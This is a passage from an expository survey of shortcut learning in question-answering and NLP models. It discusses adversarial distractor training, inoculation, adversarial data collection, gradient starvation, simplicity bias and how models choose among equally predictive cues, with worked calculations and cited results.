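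For each word in the passage and the question, Wang and Bansal added two inputs that marked whether the other text contained a synonym or an opposite, according to WordNet. Without adversarial training, these inputs raised the AddSent score by only about two points, to 44.60. When training also included varied distractors, the AddSent score reached 78.91, and the score on unaltered questions recovered to 84.49. About 64% of the remaining errors under AddSent were on questions that the network also got wrong without a distractor. In another third, 46 cases, the network took its answer from the distractor. Most of those distractors either had a changed name, which the new inputs weren't designed to catch, or were malformed and did answer the question.

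### What a few hundred examples do

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used adversarial training as a diagnostic tool. They continued training a network, already trained on the original data, on a small number of altered examples. If the network then does well on both the original and the altered tests, they reason, the original data lacked variety. If nothing changes, the network itself has a weakness. If its score on the original test falls, the altered examples conflict with the original ones, perhaps because one set contains a cue that the other lacks.

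Training BiDAF on only 400 AddSent-style examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores with and without distractors, but its performance on the original SQuAD questions fell by 7%. QANet, another reading-comprehension network, showed the same trend. Liu, Schwartz and Smith think the networks probably relied on the distractor always coming at the end.

Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on unaltered questions. The difference makes sense if position is the cue. Their training data also included the original questions, some of which had answers in the last sentence. In the 400 inoculation examples, the last sentence was always a distractor, so no example trained the network to choose an answer from it. However, further training on any small, unusual set can make a network worse at its original task, and the inoculation experiment had no control for this.

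A very quick recovery can be a sign that a network has learned a new false cue. The same paper tested networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One network closed its whole gap on a set of arithmetic problems after training on 100 examples. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules, based on whether the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear, answer 82% of the problems correctly.

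A stable score on the original test doesn't prove a deeper skill either. In another of their test sets, every altered sentence ends with "and true is true". Training on a hundred examples closed over 90% of the gap on this set without hurting the original score. The network may have learned only to ignore the phrase, which wouldn't affect its score on sentences without it. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the same concern in question answering, that a network fine-tuned on a challenge set may overfit to the set's artifacts.

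### Questions that people write to fool a model

Adversarial questions written by people might avoid teaching the model a new false cue, since people don't follow a fixed procedure. In adversarial data collection, crowdworkers write questions while a model answers them, and they earn extra for each question the model gets wrong.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar network from 2020), and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Both models had been trained on 23,100 existing questions. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, wrote five questions for each, and received the same base pay. Workers in the first two groups could double their pay by fooling the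 model every time.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For the BERT comparison, one set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, a second contained random questions from the same group of workers, whether or not they had fooled the model, and a third contained ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 questions, with the same number for each passage. The sets for the ELECTRA comparison had about 14,600 questions each. Random assignment and equal sizes make this a much cleaner comparison than one between two datasets collected by different teams.

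These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa after training on each of the BERT sets, averaged over ten runs:

| Test set | Fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP (adversarially collected) | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
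| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that people had built in a similar way and mostly hurt on the others. There were exceptions, such as RACE and Natural Questions, where RoBERTa did one or two points better with the random questions from the adversarial group than with ordinary ones. The harm was greater for BERT, which did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve out-of-distribution tests, by more than ten points of exact match on six of them.

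The workers' questions also show that people, not just programs, can skew a dataset. In the held-out part of the BERT data, 148 of the 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT was good at dates and so asked about them less. In a sample of 100 questions from each set, the adversarial sets also had more questions that needed numerical reasoning. This may be why they helped on DROP, which has many arithmetic and counting questions.

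A network trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has far fewer dates as answers in its training data, and might learn to avoid them. The study didn't check whether it did, so this is weaker evidence of a new false cue than the AddSent results. Wrong labels may also help explain why the random adversarial questions were usually better training data than the ones that fooled BERT. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one appears to have been fooled, so choosing only the questions that fooled a model also selects for mistakes. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, which would have caught only some of these mistakes.

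### What unanswerable questions teach

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 extension of SQuAD, adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones, and a model should leave them unanswered. To do so, it has to notice small differences between a question and a sentence that resembles it, which seems like useful training for resisting AddSent.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant pre-trained to fill in whole runs of words. They trained each model on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0, then attacked it with sentences similar to those from AddOneSent, using only answerable questions. At first, training on SQuAD 2.0 seemed to make the models more vulnerable. The attack lowered RoBERTa's score by 21.0 points after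 training on the original SQuAD and by 26.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0.

In many of the new errors, the networks wrongly labeled a question "unanswerable". On 20.5% of the questions, the SQuAD 2.0 version of RoBERTa answered correctly before the attack but switched to "unanswerable" after it. When Tran and colleagues made it choose an answer anyway, the loss in its score from the attack shrank to 16.4 points, less than that of the version trained on the original SQuAD. The other two networks showed the same pattern. So training on unanswerable questions did help the networks reject distractors, but this is useful in practice only if someone already knows that the question has an answer.

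The researchers suspected that the networks classified a question as answerable or unanswerable using only the sentence most similar to it. To exploit this, they designed another attack, which turns the question into a statement, puts "not" before an adjective, inserts a fake answer, and adds the result to the passage. For example, one question asks what choice is typically left independent, and the passage gives the answer, "encoding". The attack adds a sentence in which the "base64 choice" is left "not independent". A reader can see that this sentence doesn't answer the question and look elsewhere in the passage. The three networks trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost between 57 and 61 points under this attack. On 38% to 45% of the questions, they switched from a right answer to "unanswerable".

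The attack sentences are sometimes awkward, but this probably doesn't explain the collapse. In a sample of 100, Tran and colleagues judged only 8 meaningless, compared with 31 for the milder attack.

The negation attack experiment included no networks trained without SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) provides a partial control, with the same kinds of network trained on SQuAD AGent. This dataset has the same answerable questions, but its unanswerable ones are made by pairing questions with passages that don't answer them. The negation attack lowered these networks' average F1 by 43 points, from 86.2 to 42.8, compared with 54 points, from 83.3 to 29.7, for networks trained on SQuAD 2.0. The near-miss questions in SQuAD 2.0 therefore seem to account for about ten points of the loss, and most of it needs another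 explanation.

Tran and Kretchmar blame an assumption built into both datasets, that every question has either one answer or none. Once a network has found the sentence that seems to be about the question and detected a conflict, training does not reward it for searching the rest of the passage. To break the assumption, they gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second answer. They took a wrong but plausible answer, had a language model turn it into a statement that answers the question, and inserted the statement at a random place in the passage. In training, both answers counted as correct.

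They also changed the loss function, an approach to debiasing that a later section covers. Together, the second answers and the new loss function reduced the average drop in score under the two attacks from 40.7 points to 13.2. With the new loss function alone, the drop was 41.3 points, so the second answers were essential to the improvement. On answerable questions without an attack, F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.4, but the networks improved by about the same amount at recognising SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

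This gain is harder to explain by a new false cue than the gain from AddSent. The sentences inserted in training gave correct answers, while those inserted in the attacks gave wrong ones. If the networks had learned to recognise inserted sentences, they would have been more likely to take their answers from the attack sentences and would have done worse.

### Testing on a different adversary

Jia and Liang warned that anyone who trains on adversarial examples must make sure the model can't overfit the adversary. In practice, the test adversary should differ from the training adversary in every superficial respect. For a distractor sentence, these respects include its position, its fake answer, its wording pattern and the way it alters the question. If a program wrote the training distractors, people or a different program should write some of the test ones.

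Changing these features one at a time also helps. Jia and Liang's combined change showed that BiDAF hadn't become much more robust, but only Wang and Bansal's separate tests showed that position was the larger problem. Each test also needs a control score from a model without adversarial training, as in the first row of their main table. The tests should also include unaltered questions, particularly ones where the right answer has the suspicious feature. For AddSent, these would be questions answered in the last sentence of the passage. For AddSentDiverse, they would be questions where the sentence with the answer closely matches the question's wording and names someone the passage mentions only once.

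## How the share of shortcut questions changes what is learned, and why

In the first-sentence training sets, the cue worked on every question. In ordinary datasets, a shortcut works on many questions but fails on others, and a network could learn the real skill from those others. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the skill networks learn from such mixtures, varying the share of shortcut questions from 0% to 90%. They then followed the training step by step to find out why the share matters.

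### Two versions of every question

The researchers chose to test paraphrase recognition, the skill of seeing that two differently worded phrases mean the same thing. From each SQuAD question they kept, they made a challenging version, which should require this skill, and a shortcut version, which a reader can answer with either the skill or a shortcut. The two versions have the same topic and answer, so swapping one for the other changes little besides the share of shortcut questions. To make paraphrases, they used a translation program to translate sentences from English into German, then into Chinese, and then back into English.

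They built one dataset, QWM-Para, around question word matching, their name for the shortcut of taking the only phrase of the right type.

1. They kept questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", unless the sentence with the answer also contained another phrase of the right type.
2. They paraphrased the question and dropped it if more than 25% of its content words still matched the answer sentence.
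3. The paraphrased question with the full passage became the challenging version.
4. For the shortcut version, they deleted every other sentence that contained a phrase of the right type.

In the paper's example, the passage says that Forbes Magazine rated Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician, and then that she released an album with Lisa. The paraphrased question is "Who was named the most influential music girl?" In the challenging version, the reader has to choose between two people. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so the word "who" is enough to pick out Beyoncé, the only person mentioned.

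The other dataset, SpM-Para, covers simple matching, the word-overlap shortcut that AddSent exploits. Lai and colleagues paraphrased the answer sentence instead of the question. For the question "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?", the challenging passage contains only the paraphrase, in which Forbes "named Beyonce as the most influential music creator". The shortcut passage contains both the paraphrase and the original sentence, which matches the question almost word for word. They shuffled the sentences so that models couldn't use two neighbouring answer sentences as a cue.

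QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs and SpM-Para has 8,514. Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs from each training set, or 80 questions, and found that 76 had a correct answer in the passage and the other four had bad paraphrases. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, 30 needed the paraphrase, and the shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions, so the labels are only roughly right. One possible source of error is that the published procedure for QWM-Para doesn't discard passages that never had a second phrase of the right type, so the two versions of those passages are identical.

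### Scores as the share rises

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on ten mixtures of each dataset, five times per mixture, and tested them separately on challenging and shortcut versions of the questions. F1 on challenging questions fell substantially for both networks and both datasets as the share of shortcut questions in training rose. On QWM-Para, BiDAF's score on challenging questions fell from 69 when the training set had no shortcut questions to 55 when 90% were shortcut questions. Scores on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady.

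One test question asks when Luther graduated. According to the passage, he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF answered 1506 when it was trained only on challenging questions. When more than 70% of its training questions were shortcut questions, it no longer connected "graduate" with receiving a degree.

Even a score of 55 may reflect little ability to recognize paraphrases, since a network that only guessed between two names in each passage would get about half of the questions right.

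The number of challenging questions falls as the share of shortcut questions rises, so Lai and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite establish their conclusion that a high share hinders a network from learning the skill. QWM-Para has 6,306 training pairs, so if each pair supplies one question, a mixture with 90% shortcut questions has only about 630 challenging ones. The paper reports no control trained on those 630 alone. BiDAF might well score below 55 in such a control, which would mean that the shortcut questions helped with the challenging ones, though much less than additional challenging questions would have.

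Every shortcut version also contains the paraphrase, so a network could have learned from all 6,306 training pairs that different words can mean the same thing. It evidently learned much less about this from pairs where the shortcut let it answer without understanding the paraphrase.

Both networks also did much better on shortcut questions than on challenging ones after training with no shortcut questions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the networks were guessing among phrases of the right type, which works better when the passage has only one such phrase. To prevent this, they made a variant of QWM-Para with the extra sentences removed from both versions. In the challenging version, they also replaced the names, times and places with others of a random type, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on only these challenging questions, both networks scored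 about equally on the two versions. The gap reappeared as the share of shortcut questions in the training data rose.

This variant also rules out the explanation that shortcut passages are easier simply because they are shorter. But it changes what a model can learn from the challenging questions, because the question word often points away from the answer instead of leaving several candidates open, as it does in the original dataset. These questions are therefore direct evidence against the shortcut.

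### Are the shortcuts easier to learn?

Even with equal numbers of both kinds of question in training, BERT and BiDAF did much better on the shortcut ones. Lai and colleagues guessed that the shortcuts take less computation to learn. They tested this by training BERT on only one version at a time and recording how quickly, and with how many hidden units, it learned to answer its own training questions. These are the results for QWM-Para:

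| | Shortcut versions | Challenging versions |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach 90 F1 | 250 | 350 |
| Hidden units needed to reach 91 F1 | 96 | 384 |

SpM-Para gave the same ordering. BERT learned either version of the full training set within one or two passes, so the researchers used only 1,000 pairs here to make the difference visible. With batches of six questions, 250 steps is about one and a half passes through the sample, and 350 steps is about two. The researchers scored BERT on its training questions, so the figures measure how quickly it fits those questions, and some of that fit could be memorisation.

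BERT's last layer represents each word by 768 numbers, called hidden units. Lai and colleagues blanked out some of these units, so that only the rest could affect where the answer starts and ends, but left the earlier layers intact. The experiment therefore measures how many units per word BERT needs to pass the answer from its earlier layers to its output. It doesn't show that a smaller model could learn the shortcut but not the skill. They also fixed the training at 400 steps, so a network with fewer units may have needed more time.

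Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, found a similar difference in speed on another task, deciding whether two Chinese questions mean the same. They called a word biased if at least 80% of the training examples containing it had the same label. For example, the word for "handy" appeared in 35 examples, and 33 of them had the label "same meaning". About 41% of the training examples contained a biased word. Training error for BERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE, a similar network, fell faster when these examples came first and more slowly when they came last. Examples with biased words might be easier for other reasons, but the result makes it less likely that the difference in speed comes from how Lai and colleagues built their pairs.

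### The shortcut gap during training

Lai and colleagues then trained both networks on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut questions and measured the shortcut gap during training. In all eight combinations of network, dataset and share, the gap rose steeply at first, because scores on shortcut questions improved much faster.

The share of shortcut questions partly determined what happened next. With 10% shortcut questions in QWM-Para, BiDAF's gap peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24, while its score on challenging questions rose above 60. With 90%, its score on shortcut questions stayed around 85 and its score on challenging questions hardly moved over the next 800 steps. The contrast was less clear across all eight combinations. The gap shrank slightly in three of the four with 10% shortcut questions and one of the four with 90%, and stayed about the same in the others.

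Individual questions sometimes showed the same order. For example, BERT trained with 10% shortcut questions could answer the shortcut version of one SpM-Para question after 380 steps, but needed 630 for the challenging version, where it had to match "why do these defections occur" with "errors are caused by".

The proposed explanation is that a network first learns the easiest way to reduce its error. The shortcut is easy to learn, and when the share of shortcut questions is high, it answers most of the training questions. The few remaining questions then have too little effect on training for the network to learn the harder skill.

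### A small calculation

An invented model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a network chooses between two options and has two sources of information, a cue and the real skill. The cue settles a share *q* of the questions and is silent on the rest. The skill works on all of them. The probability of the right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c + b)}}$$

where *c* is 1 if the cue settles the question and 0 if it is silent, *a* is the weight on the cue, and *b* is the weight on the skill. Training with the usual loss raises *b* at a rate equal to the average of 1 − *P*, which is how far the network still is from certainty.

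Before training, *P* is 0.5 everywhere and the push towards the skill is 0.5. Once the network has learned the cue, *P* is close to 1 on the share *q*, so those questions contribute almost nothing. On the rest, *P* is still 0.5. The average push towards the skill is now

$$q \times 0 + (1 - q) \times 0.5 = 0.5(1 - q)$$

As *b* grows, the push on the remaining questions shrinks too. If the cue stays settled, *b* follows the equation

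$$b + e^b = 1 + (1 - q)\,t$$

where *t* is training time in arbitrary units, counted from when the cue was learned. This gives the time at which the network reaches a 90% probability of the right answer on questions where the cue is silent:

| Share *q* that the cue settles | Push towards the skill | Time to reach 90% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 102 |
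| 0.99 | 0.005 | 1,020 |

The network takes nine times as long to learn the skill at *q* = 0.9 as at *q* = 0.1, but it does learn it eventually, because the push toward the skill never reaches zero. If the model captured everything that matters, a high share of shortcut questions would only delay learning.

The published learning curves don't show whether that is so. BiDAF's curves for QWM-Para cover about 1,000 steps, roughly a third of the 15 passes in the paper's listed settings. A long delay and a permanent failure would both produce a flat line over that stretch.

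The calculation also doesn't explain why the model learns the cue first. At the start, the push towards the cue is 0.5*q*, which is smaller than the push towards the skill. The cue must therefore be easier to learn for some other reason, as the step counts suggest.

### When a delay becomes permanent

If the cue works on every question, *q* is 1 and the push falls to almost nothing. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a case like this and introduced the term gradient starvation for it. (The gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the weights.) In their model, one feature appears in every example of a class, and an equally reliable feature appears in only a share *λ* of them. Training stops once the network is sure of every example to within a small error *δ*. They proved that,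 under some simplifying assumptions, the network's confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}$$

If the rarer feature is in 10% of the examples and training continues until the network is 99.99% sure of each example, its confidence given only the rarer feature is at most 72%. More training raises this limit, but extremely slowly. For the limit to reach 90%, *δ*, the network's remaining doubt about each example, would have to fall to about 3 in ten billion. In theory the network still learns the rarer feature eventually, but no one would train it for that long.

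Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network got 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly worse than chance. Their cue was present in every training example, as the first-sentence cue was. In Lai's mixtures, the shortcut was never present in every example.

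*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea with a definition that doesn't depend on when training stops. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the training optimum, where further training changes nothing. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are linked in a particular way, but the proof covers only two classes and two features. It also assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights, and a loss that penalizes large weights.

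A penalty of this kind changes the small calculation too. Suppose the cue is so strong that its questions stay settled, and that the penalty pulls the skill's weight back with a force of 0.01*b*. Training then stops making progress where the push and the pull are equal:

$$\frac{1 - q}{1 + e^b} = 0.01\,b$$

On questions where the cue doesn't indicate an answer, the final probability of the right answer is about 96% at *q* = 0.1 and 84% at *q* = 0.9. The model never loses the skill completely, but the difference remains however long training continues.

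*Gradient Starvation* also reports an experiment that supports the mechanism. The researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. When they replaced the penalty on weights with a penalty on confident outputs, so that easy examples would keep contributing to training, accuracy rose to 68.4%. This network's predictions still followed the colour when it was shown colour without a digit, so it had learned both the digits' shapes and the colour cue. However, the researchers chose the settings using the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

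### A cue that is silent on one example in ten

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the "delay" prediction directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. To define "simple" precisely, they used artificial data in which each example is a list of numbers, and each number is enough on its own to separate the two classes. A rule based on the simplest number needs only one cut, with one class above it and the other below. For a complex number, the classes alternate in several bands, so a rule needs several cuts.

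The networks trained on these data used only the simplest number. When the researchers scrambled all the complex numbers, the predictions stayed the same, even with 249 complex numbers and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex numbers, since those trained without the simple one did so and reached 100%.

In one experiment, the simple number was uninformative on 10% of the examples, while each complex number remained perfectly reliable. This corresponds to the small calculation with *q* = 0.9. A network that follows the simple number and guesses on the other 10% scores 90% plus half of 10%, or 95%. If the network only learned the skill late, long training should raise its score to 100%.

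Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings and still found that the networks relied only on the simple number. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test but between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have got most of the uninformative training examples right in some way that didn't work on new ones. They most likely memorised them, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

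If so, the small calculation leaves out something important. In it, the network can reduce the remaining error only by learning the skill, but a real network can also memorise the leftover questions. Once it has done that, training no longer pushes it towards the skill. Memorising is presumably easier when fewer questions are left over, so a high share of shortcut questions would both weaken the push towards the skill and make it easier for memorising to remove that push.

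This could have happened in Lai's mixtures with 90% shortcut questions, where only about 630 challenging questions were left. To check, one could compare a network's scores on the challenging questions it trained on with its scores on new ones. If both are low, it hasn't learned the skill yet. If only the new ones are low, it has probably memorised the answers, and more training is unlikely to help.

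Shah and colleagues also proved a version of simplicity bias for a network with one hidden layer. After a small number of training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, but its weights on the complex input have barely moved. Their proof uses the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an answer is right by a set margin. The loss in the small calculation never quite reaches zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show that question-answering networks would get stuck.

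It is also hard to say what counts as a simple feature of a text, since nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a paraphrase. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features had no general definition. They offer a rigorous definition and proof, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

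### How available the skill already is

For language, a more practical measure is how easily one can read a feature off a pre-trained network. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this extractability. They measured it by training a classifier to detect the feature and recording how many bits it takes to transmit the right labels with the classifier's help. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had introduced this measure because accuracy alone ignores effort, which can mean a larger classifier or more data. Lai's step counts and hidden units are cruder attempts at the same thing. (Shinoda and colleagues applied description lengths to question-answering shortcuts, which the next section covers.)

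Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was whether the sequence contained a 2, and the real rule varied. They began with data in which the cue and the rule always agreed, then replaced some examples with ones where the cue was present but the correct answer under the rule was the opposite. When the rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue, replacing 0.1% of the examples was enough for the network to follow the rule without error. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making mistakes even after a large share of the examples had been replaced.

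They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using 20 pairs, each with a rule and a cue. In one pair, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the cue. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but leaves the cue in place.

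For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples that made a model almost perfect. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models learned the rule even without counterexamples. This fits the earlier finding that RoBERTa tended to use a linguistic rule when a surface rule fitted the data equally well.

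BERT and T5 learned every rule almost perfectly when there was no competing cue, so an inability to learn the rules can't explain their failures. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a feature that is easy to extract can hide a harder one during fine-tuning. They add that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. Testing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the model's behaviour also changes.

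Extractability helps predict what a model will learn, but measuring it after training doesn't show what the model uses. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses a finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that a cue can be easier to extract from a model trained on balanced data, where the cue doesn't predict the answer. The paper's explanation is that some cues combine with other features the model needs.

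The counterexamples in these experiments also differ from Lai's challenging questions in that the cue gives the wrong answer instead of just not helping. In the small calculation, a question on which the cue doesn't help starts with a push of 0.5 towards the skill and none against the cue. If the cue strongly favours the wrong answer, *P* is close to 0, so the pushes towards the skill and against the cue are both close to 1. Questions that contradict a shortcut should therefore be at least twice as effective, at first, as questions on which it doesn't help. If only a limited number of questions can be added to weaken a shortcut, ones that contradict it should work better.

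### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

The shrinking push is the part of this explanation most likely to hold for larger models. Developers usually fine-tune language models with the same kind of loss as in the small calculation, so the push should shrink in the same way at any model size.

The cue's head start is less certain. Lai's BiDAF had to learn about paraphrases mostly from a few thousand questions. A model that has seen far more text may recognise paraphrases as readily as names, which would leave the shortcut with little or no advantage. On Lovering's evidence, the same model should still be at risk of learning other shortcuts in place of skills that pre-training has not made easy to extract.

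It is less certain that the theorems apply to extractive models, because these choose among all the words of a passage using many features at once. The linear approximation in *Gradient Starvation* is probably more accurate for fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments to a network that already works, than for training from scratch, but this is a guess. The evidence in both that paper and Shah's comes mainly from images and artificial data.

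Fine-tuning is also short. Lai and colleagues trained BERT for three passes, and a skill that takes nine times as long to learn as it otherwise would may not be learned in that time. The model would then be used without the skill, even if longer training would have taught it.

Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for its answers instead of being shown the right ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested whether Lovering's account extends to reinforcement learning and found the same kind of bias. That makes sense if the model can already get most of the reward by relying on a cue, since it then has few failures left to learn from.

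In Ma and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to rely less on early documents, which is evidence that fine-tuning can still teach a cue to a model much larger than BERT. The experiment doesn't test the explanation given here, because it didn't compare how quickly the model learned the cue and the skill. None of this applies when a cue appears only in the examples in a model's prompt, because no gradient updates the model's weights there.

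## Which cue a model prefers when several would work

A network can often learn any of several shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues asked which one it learns when several work on every training question, as they would if every question were like "Who gave Tarn its harbour?" They use "learnability" to mean how easily a network learns a given shortcut.

If all the shortcuts always work in training, they are equally predictive. A model's preference among them then probably reflects what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input.

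### Five shortcuts on equal terms

Shinoda and colleagues defined three shortcuts for extractive questions. Answer position means looking in the first sentence, and type matching means taking the only phrase of the right type. Word matching means looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. These invented questions about the Tarn passage show how the three come apart:

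| Question | Answer | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the harbour at Tarn? | Edith Marlow | works | works | works |
| When did Tarn get the harbour that the sea wall protects? | 1884 | works | fails | fails |
| When did ships give up Tarn, after a storm broke the wall? | 1931 | fails | works | fails |
| How long was the barrier that sheltered the harbour at Tarn? | half a mile | fails | fails | works |

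The other two shortcuts apply to multiple-choice questions. Word-label correlation means picking the option that contains a word associated with correct answers. Lexical overlap means picking the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage or the question.

The researchers trained the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa only on questions like the one in the top row, where every shortcut for that format works. They then tested both models on questions like those in the other rows, where only one shortcut works. They used SQuAD and NaturalQuestions for the extractive format, and RACE and ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions, for multiple choice.

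### Position and telltale words win

In extractive question answering, both networks scored highest on questions where only the position cue led to the answer, throughout training and on both datasets. This is consistent with Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT readily learns to look in the first sentence, and shows that BERT does so even when other shortcuts would also work.

The networks scored higher on questions where position and another shortcut both worked than on questions where only position did. A network that used only position would gain nothing from the second shortcut, so Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a mixture of shortcuts. They are probably right, but questions with a second shortcut may also be easier to answer by reading. If the sentence with the answer repeats the question's wording, any reader will find it sooner.

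The same problem affects the ranking, since each shortcut is tested on its own group of questions, and some groups may be harder than others. A control model trained on unbiased questions would show how much the difficulty varies. The risk looks small for position, because BERT trained on all of SQuAD did equally well on first-sentence questions and on the rest. Questions that only word matching or type matching can solve might be harder, but nobody has measured this.

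Images allow a cleaner comparison. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which, for example, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label. They then tested every cue on the same set of pictures, which combined these features in every possible way, and checked which feature each prediction followed. Three quite different kinds of network all preferred colour, even though the cues had been equally predictive in training. When the researchers scored the predictions by colour, accuracy was near 100%.

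On both multiple-choice datasets, models relied more on lexical overlap at first but more on word-label correlation by the end of training. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a network needs a few hundred training steps to learn that a particular word goes with right answers. BERT and RoBERTa may learn overlap sooner because they are built around attention, which compares each word with all the others. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

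### Finding the telltale word

To find a word that gives answers away, one could list the words that most often appear in right options. Very rare words would top the list, because a word that occurs once, in a right option, has a perfect record. Shinoda and colleagues therefore used a *z*-statistic, which also takes account of how often the word occurs:

$$z^* = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

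Here *n* is the number of options that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of them that are right, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected by chance, which is 0.25 with four options. Suppose a word occurs in 400 options, of which 140 are right. Then *p̂* is 0.35, the denominator is about 0.022, and *z** is 4.6. A word that occurs in four options, three of them right, has a higher *p̂* of 0.75 but a *z** of only 2.3, because four cases are little evidence.

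The formula above is from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). Shinoda and colleagues cite it but print it without subtracting *p*<sub>0</sub>, and they print it that way again in their Japanese paper, *質問応答モデルはどのショートカットを優先して学習するか？* (篠田, 菅原 and 相澤, 2024). Without the subtraction, the formula would mostly give high scores to common words. A word that was right exactly as often as chance would score 11.5 after 400 occurrences and 58 after 10,000.

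The mistake seems to be only in the printing. The highest value the researchers report for RACE is 23.6, for "and". Under the printed formula, any word at the chance rate would score higher than that once it occurred in about 1,700 options. RACE has nearly 400,000 options, so "the" would easily have scored higher, yet it isn't among the top seven words. The researchers must have subtracted the chance rate in their calculation.

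The next words after "and" are "above", "may", "b", "c", "might" and "objective". Some of these seem to reflect exam writers' habits. "Above", "b" and "c" probably come from options such as "all of the above" and "both B and C", and a statement with "may" or "might" is harder to make false.

### Why a single word should tell a reader nothing

Besides finding such words, Gardner and colleagues wanted to explain what makes a correlation spurious, since a word like "amazing" really is more common in favourable film reviews. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single simple feature should carry information about the answer. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the sentence as a whole. They call a task a competency problem if every answer is equally likely given any one feature.

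Few real datasets meet this standard. As a simple model of how people spoil them, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source but throws away a share *r* of those in which a certain word appears with a negative label. Among the examples that remain with that word, the share with a positive label is

$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

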